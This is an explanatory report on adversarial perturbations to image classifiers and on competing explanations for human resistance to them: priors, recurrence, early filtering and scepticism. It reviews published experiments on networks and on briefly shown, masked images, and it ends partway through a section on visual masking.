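# Do Human Visual Priors Explain Why People Resist Adversarial Perturbations?

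## Adversarial perturbations and the explanations offered for human resistance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually an artificial neural network, a program that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. Its millions of adjustable numbers are set by training on labelled photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that such networks, though accurate on ordinary photographs, change their answers when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. People still see what was there before. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) gives an example using a photograph of bananas. Changing no pixel value by more than one per cent of its range was enough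 to make ResNet-50, a widely used network, label the photograph a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile.

Researchers disagree about why people resist adversarial perturbations. Some attribute this resistance to what people know about the visual world, and others to the circuitry of the brain or the optics of the eye. Some doubt that anyone has properly tested human resistance yet.

### How to compute a perturbation

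A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Scale them to run from 0 to 1 and call the whole image x. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an attack on x, whose correct category is c\*, as a search for a change δ that meets two conditions:

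- the most probable category for x + δ is no longer c\*;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value, and ℓ2, the length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of all 150,528 squared differences. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses a particular wrong answer beforehand, such as "crocodile".

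Random changes within a small budget rarely fool the network, so the attacker uses the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error would grow if that value went up slightly. Because a network is a chain of known mathematical operations, a computer can work backwards through the chain to get all the rates at once. The attack nudges every value in the direction that increases the error, pulls any value outside the budget back within it, and repeats. This widely used method is called projected gradient descent.

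The large number of input values helps explain why tiny changes are enough to alter the output. If every value mattered equally, 150,528 changes that all pushed the output in the same direction would move it about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as changes of the same size in random directions, which mostly cancel out.

An adversarial attack succeeds if it causes a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this definition does not require people to disagree with the network or the change to be invisible. If it did, no perturbation could count as adversarial for people. They treat the label people gave the clean image as the correct one for the perturbed image, assuming that a small change does not alter the true category.

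### White-box and transfer attacks

Computing a target's gradients requires access to its internals, and an attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. Without it, an attacker can compute the perturbation on one system and try it on another, which is called a transfer attack (many papers say "black-box"). Transfer attacks between networks often work, but less reliably than white-box attacks. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations on ten networks together. Networks in that group, such as ResNet-101 and Inception V4, classified none of the perturbed images correctly. Against two networks outside the group, the same kind of attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

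People have only ever faced transfer attacks. Nobody can read out the connection strengths in a person's visual system, and Wichmann and Geirhos note that human perception "does not provide gradients". It is also noisy and depends on what the observer has just seen. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct attack. The team recorded 22 face-selective neurons in one macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects, and fitted a network to predict their responses. The network captured about 40% of the variation in responses to new images. The researchers computed perturbations on this substitute and showed the resulting images to monkeys and people. They call the method "gray box", which is fair, but the gradients still came from a partial model of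 one monkey's neurons. Even the optimised attack on flies in *FlyHack* (2026) ran on a simulation constrained by the insect's wiring diagram and involved no living flies.

An attacker could in principle work without gradients by asking a person to judge images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which two networks disagree, using only the networks' outputs. Each search tested 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or as many as 11,000 images for a single result, while adjusting only 130 numbers that controlled an image generator. A person would have to judge a comparable number of images without tiring or becoming inconsistent, and a search over all 150,528 pixel values would presumably need far more.

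### Budgets on one scale

Experiments state their budgets in different units, and the table sets out the conversions. For a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, dividing the ℓ2 length by 388 gives the root-mean-square change per value. Multiplying that by 255 converts it to brightness levels, the steps from 0 to 255 in which ordinary image files store each value. An ℓ∞ budget only caps the ℓ2 length, which reaches that cap when every value changes by the full amount. Yuan and colleagues report the mean squared error, whose square root is already the root-mean-square change per value. The smallest ℓ∞ budget in the table comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

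| Budget | Change per value (levels out of 255) | ℓ2 length at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 of 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| ℓ2 of 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ of 2 levels, smallest in Veerabadran and colleagues | up to 2 | up to 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ of 0.01, the bananas of Wichmann and Geirhos | up to 2.6 | up to 3.9 |
| ℓ∞ of 4/255, the robust networks of Reznik and colleagues | up to 4 | up to 6.1 |
| ℓ2 of 30 | 20 | 30 |
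| Mean squared error of 800, largest in Yuan and colleagues | 28 | 43 |
| ℓ∞ of 32 levels, main condition in Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32 | up to 48.7 |
| Swapping a human face for the closest of 250 monkey faces | 53 | 80 |

The last row, from measurements by Yuan and colleagues, shows why budgets have to be limited, since a change of 53 levels is enough to replace the picture outright. At the other end, a change that averages less than one level may be lost when the image is saved. Elsayed and colleagues note that the field's best-known example, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, uses a perturbation too small for an ordinary eight-bit image file to store.

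The ℓ2 length grows with the number of pixels. The same 16 levels come to about 24 on a 224-pixel image and about 42 on a 384-pixel one, a size Veerabadran and colleagues also used, so the change per value is the safer comparison. No norm measures what people can see, however. Images that look identical can be far apart by these measures, and images that look different can be close together, according to work cited in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019).

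### Adversarial training

A white-box attack typically defeats a standard network, meaning one trained only on ordinary images, completely. Salvatore and colleagues report a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of small test photographs, but none of them after an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Each training step attacks the current network and then adjusts it to classify the perturbed images correctly. The aim is to minimise the worst error that any perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over the training images. In practice, a few gradient steps approximate the worst case. The four adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained against three-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. They classify 71.0% to 79.7% of clean photographs correctly, and 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of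 strong attacks. The AutoAttack scores are upper bounds on the networks' robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them.

The method makes answers stable in a small neighbourhood around natural images. It does not directly constrain where the boundary between two categories runs farther out, and there the networks differ from people. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 controversial stimuli, images on which two classifiers confidently give different answers, and had 60 people choose between the two categories. On the images aimed at it, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The majority vote of other people predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. A network can therefore resist small perturbations without categorizing images as people do, so its resistance alone is weak evidence that it works like human vision.

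### One pass or many

Most image classifiers are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through them once, from input to decision. The visual cortex also has recurrent connections. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) distinguish two types: lateral connections, which return a stage's output to the same stage, and feedback connections, which send it to an earlier stage. Both types let the system revise an initial estimate.

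A feedforward network can compute any function that the brain computes through recurrence, at least if the process ends in finite time. Copying the recurrent network once for every time step and connecting the copies in sequence produces a deeper feedforward network that computes the same function. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that no task strictly requires recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but reply that the unrolled network may be too large for any real brain or computer, and that reusing the same connections may make a good solution easier to learn. The open question is therefore whether recurrence makes robust vision easier to achieve with limited hardware and limited experience.

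### Perception as inference, and three meanings of "prior"

Many theories of perception treat seeing as a problem of working back from an image to its cause. Bayes' rule states how to do it:

p(class | image) ∝ p(image | class) × p(class)

The left side is the probability of a category given the image. On the right, p(class) is how common the category was to begin with, and the likelihood, p(image | class), is how probable this image would be if the category were present. If bananas turn up in kitchens a thousand times as often as crocodiles, "crocodile" is the better answer for a kitchen photograph only if the photograph is more than a thousand times as probable under "crocodile" as under "banana".

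A generative classifier needs a model of how objects, poses and lighting produce images, and a hypothesis does badly if it leaves most of the image unexplained. A standard network learns a direct mapping from image to label, so it can rely on any pattern that separates the categories in its training data, even one that accounts for little of the image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte hypothesise that this is one reason slight alterations can fool feedforward networks.

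The word "prior" now has several meanings in this debate, and conflating them leads to faulty arguments. In its narrowest Bayesian sense, it means p(class) alone, but researchers who say that human priors make people resistant usually mean something else.

The term "visual priors" sometimes means assumptions about how images arise, such as that light comes from above, that surfaces continue behind whatever hides them, or that a banana has a particular outline from each angle. In Bayes' rule, these assumptions are mostly part of the likelihood.

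An inductive bias is a learner's tendency, present before it sees any data, to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Newborn brains and untrained networks both have inductive biases. Wichmann and Geirhos cite experiments in which people learning new objects relied on shape even when texture was the better cue, and the experimenters attributed this to an inductive bias.

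An observer who has learned from experience to trust contours over fine texture may resist many perturbations without representing anything about how images are formed. A feedforward network could learn the same habit from the right training images.

In this report, a "visual prior" is anything an observer assumes about the world and its images before seeing the current image, whether learned or inborn. This includes both assumptions about how images arise and learned habits. A learner's inductive bias helps determine which priors it ends up with.

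### The four explanations

According to the priors account, people resist adversarial perturbations because they use their knowledge of the visual world to interpret images. A perturbation may slightly change thousands of pixels to push a classifier toward the label "crocodile", but it doesn't add a snout, legs or scales, so a person who expects crocodiles to have these features has no reason to change their answer.

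The recurrence account attributes human resistance to recurrent signals within and between stages of the visual system. On this account, the brain's first pass over an image may be nearly as vulnerable to perturbations as a feedforward network, but later activity corrects its errors.

One explanation is that early visual processing filters out the perturbation before recognition begins. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and Elsayed and colleagues observe that a pattern cannot affect perception if seeing it would require sharp peripheral vision. Early visual cortex might discard more of the perturbation.

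The remaining account holds that human resistance is partly or wholly illusory. Nobody can compute an attack on a human brain, so people have seen only perturbations designed to fool something else. Salvatore and colleagues rate human vision as far more robust than any network, but add that the evidence may show only that people are not fooled by perturbations that fool networks.

This sceptical view deserves attention because networks also appear more robust when an attack was designed for another system. Reznik and colleagues' four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images aimed at other classifiers, but fell to chance level on images aimed at them. Niko Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological vision may have similar weaknesses specific to each observer. Nobody has been able to test this, because it would require designing an attack for one particular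 person.

Wichmann and Geirhos take the opposite view. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no ℓ∞ change of 0.01 will make people classify those bananas as a crocodile. They concede that the answer is strictly unknown, but argue that people recognise objects largely by shape, which tiny changes cannot alter much. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes errors on noisy images must also have adversarial perturbations if its inputs have enough dimensions. This argument counts against the conjecture but does not refute it, because it does not establish how large the perturbations would have to be for people.

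Salvatore and colleagues compare the images that a standard network confidently assigns to one category with natural photographs of a category. The network's set varies along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. It fills so much of the space that it lies close to every image, which would explain why a small step reaches it. The photographs vary along roughly 20 dimensions. This geometric comparison does not establish that human resistance is real, because the figure of 20 comes from collections of photographs. The comparison needs the set of all images that people would confidently call a cat, including drawings and odd textures, which nobody has measured.

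These explanations are compatible. A prior may take effect through recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that expectations tied to the present situation, which are stored outside the visual cortex, can reach it only through feedback, and that checking a hypothesis against the image naturally takes several rounds. But neither explanation implies the other, because fixed knowledge about edges or lighting may be stored in feedforward connections, and recurrent circuits can sharpen a signal without using a model of the world. The eye may also remove part of a perturbation before a prior or a recurrent circuit deals with the rest.

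People's apparent resistance is also a matter of degree. Experiments have found that perturbations made for networks sway people's choices somewhat. Elsayed and colleagues found that their perturbations fooled people under time pressure but not people who had no time limit, and they suggested two possible explanations. Lateral and feedback connections may make unhurried viewers truly robust, or unhurried viewers may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that a feedforward network is poorly suited to finding.

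## Predictive patterns that people ignore: the argument from human priors

A standard network can use any pattern that predicts the label, so a faint regularity in the pixels of cat photographs is as useful to it as whiskers if it predicts "cat" equally well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people do not notice, and that adversarial perturbations work because a small change can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why transfer attacks work.

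They conclude from this that robust networks will need human priors built into their training. Their evidence about networks is strong, but it gives much weaker support for conclusions about people.

### Useful but fragile features

For a task with two categories, write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average 0 across all images with a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues apply two tests to it:

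- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to share the label's sign;
- f is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has chosen, for each image, the permitted change δ that lowers y · f(x + δ) the most.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unperturbed images but stops being predictive under adversarial perturbations within a given budget. Standard training optimizes only for prediction on unperturbed images. A feature can be robust at one perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one.

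*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose each "image" is a list of 10,001 numbers. The first is a strong feature, either +1 or −1, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. The other 10,000 are weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, so guessing from one alone gives 50.8% accuracy.

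Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.02, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every number by 0.04 against the label. For any one weak feature, this is a twenty-fifth of its normal spread. But the average of the weak features is now centered on −0.02 instead of 0.02, and its accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.96, so it keeps its sign and is still right 95% of the time.

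A learner trained only to maximize accuracy on clean data will combine all the features, strong and weak. In this example, the best combination is 99.2% accurate on clean data, but the same attack cuts its accuracy to below 10%. Ignoring the weak features lowers clean accuracy by about four points and keeps accuracy under attack at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this set-up, accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the error rate on clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the data distribution itself.

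### Rebuilding the training set

Ilyas and colleagues separated strong and weak features indirectly, because real photographs don't have these features labeled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. For images this size, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of 2.3 brightness levels per value.

To build their robust training set, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. For each photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the network's last internal layer. They gave the new image the original's label. Anything the network ignored came from the random starting photograph, so it had no systematic relation to that label. They built the non-robust set the same way from a standard network, and its images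 tend to look like the random starting photographs.

They then trained new networks on both sets with standard training and tested them on ordinary photographs.

| Training | Clean photographs | Attack, ℓ2 of 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
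| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was never trained on attacked images, yet at the smaller perturbation budget it classifies about ten times as many images correctly as the standard network. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, barely lowered its score. Its robustness came from adversarial training indirectly, since an adversarially trained network was used to make its training images. A good part of the robustness was lost in this transfer, but training on the images was enough to pass on the rest, even to networks of a different design.

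### Learning from the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph until a standard network assigned it to another category, then labelled it with that category. For example, a picture of a cat, with changes people can hardly see, became a training example of "deer". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second collection, of larger photographs in nine animal groups, the score was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original photographs with their correct labels.

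The cat's shape is still visible in the training image, but the researchers chose the new labels at random, so shape doesn't help predict them. The perturbation has added faint patterns that the first network associates with deer, and these patterns predict the label. The new network learns them, and it recognises real deer because real photographs of deer contain the same patterns.

Gabriel Goh questioned this version because a perturbation might also slightly strengthen robust features, and with random labels even a slight correlation could be enough to learn from. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that such leakage occurs and pointed to a stricter version, in which every category takes the label of the next one on the list. Every cat is labelled "deer", so shape now predicts the new label, and a network that relied on shape would call an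 ordinary photograph of a cat a deer. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint patterns than from the shapes.

When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% true labels and 65.5% shifted ones. This control suggests that the faint patterns come from what standard networks use, not from perturbing images in general.

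### The inference about people

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". A network is trained only to be accurate, and using faint patterns is not a mistake by that standard, because the patterns are real and improve its accuracy on new photographs. Its answer on the perturbed image looks wrong because people chose the measure of similarity under which the clean and perturbed images count as the same.

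They draw a similar conclusion about interpretability. If a network's answer depends partly on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation that shows only the meaningful patterns leaves out part of the cause. They therefore want to build human priors into training, and they describe adversarial training as one way to enforce a prior over the features a network learns.

Their mathematical model shows how little this prior contains. The model has two overlapping clouds of points, one per category. The best classifier relies most on directions in which the points vary little, because even a small displacement in those directions is informative. The attacker's budget, however, limits changes equally in all directions. Vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two ways of measuring distance. Adversarial training blends them, which makes the classifier less sensitive in the directions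 where small changes mattered most. The prior amounts to a rule to distrust features that small changes can flip, and it includes nothing about how light falls or what a crocodile looks like.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

In 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies that included Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran argued that some perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. The attack uses one target network and ten others of the same design. Each step changes the image to push the target toward a chosen wrong category while keeping the other ten on the right answer. A pattern that really indicated the wrong category would mislead the other ten as well, so the attack should avoid it.

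With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network of the same design 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

| Source of the perturbations | True label given | Shifted label given |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard network, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
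| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned the shapes and almost nothing else. The rows for ordinary attacks confirm that such perturbations carry useful patterns, since 23.7% is well above chance. But in the ℓ∞ case, the new network followed shape more often than the faint patterns. The preference for faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found evidently depends on the set-up.

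Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell black squares from white ones. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training images had the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels classified almost every test image differently after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

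Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They had meant to claim only that many perturbations, not all, exploit useful features, so repairing accidental flaws will not remove the problem. They added that perturbations that neither transfer between models nor help train new ones are what their account of transfer predicts.

The distinction matters because researchers have tested human resistance only with transfer attacks. A second network with the same design and training data resists nearly all of Nakkiran's special perturbations, so resisting them doesn't require a better prior. If people also resist them, that needs no special explanation. Human resistance to ordinary perturbations is more interesting, because these mislead other networks about half the time or more but hardly mislead people at all.

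### Patterns people can recognise

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that this is too strong for at least some perturbations. For each of 200 photographs from 20 categories, the researchers averaged 2,700 perturbations, generated from 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. A single network's perturbation looks like static, but the average, shown alone with its contrast stretched, often looks like the photographed object with light and dark reversed. People shown the averages from one attack method chose the right category 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

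The averaged perturbations also cut the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2% at a size of 0.02 per pixel value (about five brightness levels). Perturbations from a single network cut it only to 63.3%. When only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline was kept, accuracy was between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method, compared with 60.6% to 69.0% when only the part outside was kept.

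Much of the damage, then, comes from a faint negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. People use those features too, but they still recognise a slightly paler frog as a frog. Here people and networks seem to differ less in which features they use than in how much weakening they can tolerate, and the argument that people ignore certain predictive patterns does not explain that difference. However, averaging over 270 networks may bring out exactly the part of a perturbation that people can recognise and discard the rest. These results also come from untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues more often found features of the new category added to the image.

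### Packing many features into few units

A rival explanation starts from the limited size of networks. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 categories from a layer of 512 units, each of which outputs one number. It can do so by superposition, which means representing more features than there are units by letting them share units. Each feature gets a direction in the space of unit activities, and the directions overlap. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1, then reading out feature j gives

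a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

This sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "crocodile" by 0.05. Raising each by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the crocodile reading, as much as a crocodile feature at full strength. The weak features in the earlier example added up in the same way, but they were evidence about the label, whereas these 400 may have nothing to do with crocodiles.

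Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when each feature was rarer in the data. Vulnerability mostly rose as they packed in more, except for one dip where features settled into opposed pairs. Adversarial training led the networks to pack in fewer features.

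Gorton and Lewis could not directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized ResNet-18, so they estimated it by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoder rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Images perturbed by a multi-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, but acknowledge that their results don't rule out other causes.

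Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a simple linear network, they could calculate the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps between features alone. The perturbations that gradient attacks found pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to explanations based on the data.

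The two explanations overlap. According to Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the training data shape how a network arranges its features, so similar data lead to similar weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis also argue, but do not test, that the perturbations in the mislabelled images activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right.

If superposition causes most of the vulnerability, a brain that arranged its features differently from a network would resist that network's perturbations without any prior against them, though it might still have weaknesses of its own. This is a conjecture, because the evidence for superposition here comes from artificial networks, but it fits the sceptical account at least as well as the priors account.

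### Why people do not use these patterns

Ilyas and colleagues give good evidence that standard networks use fragile patterns, but they did not investigate why people don't. They take people's insensitivity to these patterns as a premise, inferring that a perturbed cat keeps its robust cat features partly from the fact that people still see a cat. Tsipras and colleagues likewise expect people to be unaffected because the permitted changes are small. They suggest that this insensitivity is why networks beat people on some image benchmarks, which would match the learner in the example that loses four points by ignoring weak features. But that learner would lose the same four points if it could not detect those features at all.

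*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) is more careful here. It describes non-robust features as ones that people fail to recognise "for whatever reason", and suggests lower visual acuity or an inability to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image as possible reasons. Neither is a prior, because people who cannot perceive a pattern will ignore it even if they have no assumption against trusting it.

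The network trained on the robust training set had standard training, with nothing to discourage it from using fragile features. It became more robust because its training images no longer contained many fragile features that predicted the label. If the eye removed the same patterns from all visual input, the brain would become more robust for the same reason. The experiment is usually cited as evidence for human priors, but it supports filtering by the eye about equally well.

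The case for priors is stronger where the training examples leave the answer open. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment in which a network was trained to tell apart points on two nested high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million examples it made no errors on 10 million random test points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so an attacker could still find points that it got wrong. The essay notes that a person would need far fewer examples to notice that every point lies at one of two exact distances from the center. An inductive bias toward such simple rules would settle cases that the data leave open, which would protect against accidental flaws like those in Nakkiran's squares. But it would not by itself make anyone ignore a pattern that does predict the category.

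To explain why people ignore these predictive patterns, the priors account needs evidence that people can perceive and could use them, but give them little weight because of what they assume about images. Experiments that try to teach people unfamiliar predictive features bear on this directly. If people could not learn to use the patterns even with ample practice and feedback, a limit on what they can see would be the simpler explanation. Classifiers with an explicit model of how images arise can instead show whether such knowledge is enough to make a machine robust.

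## Testing people with brief, masked images

The argument from human priors assumes that people ignore the patterns in an adversarial perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues tested this assumption by showing people images very briefly. Their results are also relevant to whether recurrence protects people who can look for longer.

### The experiment

Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a screen with a high refresh rate in a dim room. In each trial they looked at a cross, then saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. They had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

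The random patterns are masks. Showing a mask right after an image, known as backward masking, makes the image harder to see, and many researchers think this is because the mask interrupts recurrent processing. The short display was also meant to make people err more often. People with time to look hardly ever confuse a cat with a dog, so a small effect on their accuracy would not show up.

The team set the ℓ∞ budget at 32 brightness levels. They gave each of the ten networks behind the attack a simulated retina as its first stage. This retina, based on measurements of the macaque visual system, blurs the image more towards its edges, so the attack couldn't rely on detail too fine for peripheral vision. The team kept only the perturbed images that fooled all ten networks.

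People saw clean images, perturbed images, and images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the size of the pixel changes the same, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the object. If people do worse with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, the size of the pixel changes cannot be the reason. The flipped perturbations changed the classifications of two networks outside the group of ten on at most 1.5% of images.

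The position of the noise could still explain the effect. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up the object's edges, which a flipped perturbation would mostly miss. Breaking up a cat's edges makes it harder to recognise, but doesn't necessarily make it look more like a dog.

### When both answers are wrong

To deal with this problem, the team added a condition in which they took a picture of something unrelated, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed it towards "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels. They then asked people which of the two it was. Neither answer was correct, so the perturbation could not lower accuracy. If it only made the image worse, people would have to guess, and they would pick the target category half the time.

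People chose the attacker's category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associate, at least weakly, with that category. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. The vegetable perturbations also transferred least well to the two outside networks, succeeding 57% and 74% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for the other pairs.

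This is a very sensitive test. Someone who sees an aeroplane with a slightly furry texture has a reason to press "dog" without seeing a dog. The result shows that the perturbations influence choices in the intended direction, but not that people misperceive the object.

When the correct answer was available, most people were less accurate on the perturbed images than on either kind of control.

| Pair | People tested | Worse than on clean images | Worse than on flipped control | Flipped control comparison, all trials pooled |
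|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 |

The counts of people give weaker evidence than the pooled results. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, yields p = 0.02 for vegetables but 0.18 for cats and dogs and 0.15 for spiders and snakes. Roughly a third of the people tested on each pair did no worse with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped control.

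A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suspected that cats and dogs look alike when shown this briefly. That may explain why people make mistakes, but not why they make more when the perturbation is the right way up than when it is upside down.

Even with so little time, people did far better than the networks. The two outside networks classified only 6% to 17% of the perturbed images correctly, and in slides from September 2018 Elsayed and colleagues describe time-limited people as "much more robust than ML models". If the display did limit people to feedforward processing, that processing resists these perturbations much better than a standard network does, and recurrence cannot explain that part of the difference.

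### Fast and slow answers

Elsayed and colleagues also split the answers from the condition with two wrong options into thirds by response time. The bias towards the attacker's category was significant in the fastest third but not in the slowest. This could mean that fast answers come from the brain's first pass and that recurrent processing has corrected the slow ones, but the result doesn't establish this.

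They suggest that when a perturbation works well on someone, that person feels more confident and answers sooner. The pairs with the strongest bias also had the fastest answers. When the correct answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to perturbed images, perhaps because the object and the perturbation favored different answers. Only two of those comparisons were significant, however, and a significant result in one third and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the two thirds differ.

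The response speeds are also a problem for the recurrence interpretation. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes an experiment in which people pressed a button for the letter P but not for B or R. On some trials, a P appeared for 26 milliseconds before another letter replaced it, so people consciously saw only the second letter. Correct responses began about 290 milliseconds after the P appeared. For roughly the next 25 milliseconds, people responded as if no second letter had followed.

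The period in which answers reflect only the first pass therefore seems to last about as long as the delay before the mask. That would be about 63 milliseconds in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, and the fastest third of button presses probably spans a wider range.

### From brief images to recurrence

The argument that recurrence protects people has three steps:

- a 63-millisecond image followed by masks leaves people with little more than feedforward processing;
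- perturbations fool people who see images this way, but not people with unlimited time;
- unlimited time adds recurrent processing, so recurrent processing provides the protection.

Elsayed and colleagues say only that their results suggest lateral and feedback connections are relevant to human robustness. They also raise the possibility that people who have more time to look may be vulnerable to attacks that feedforward networks can't produce. The experiment can't rule this out because it used no attacks computed on a recurrent system.

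### How much recurrence a mask removes

Masks seem to affect late activity more than early activity. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing. In these recordings, masks suppressed firing after about 100 milliseconds but generally did not change the earlier response.

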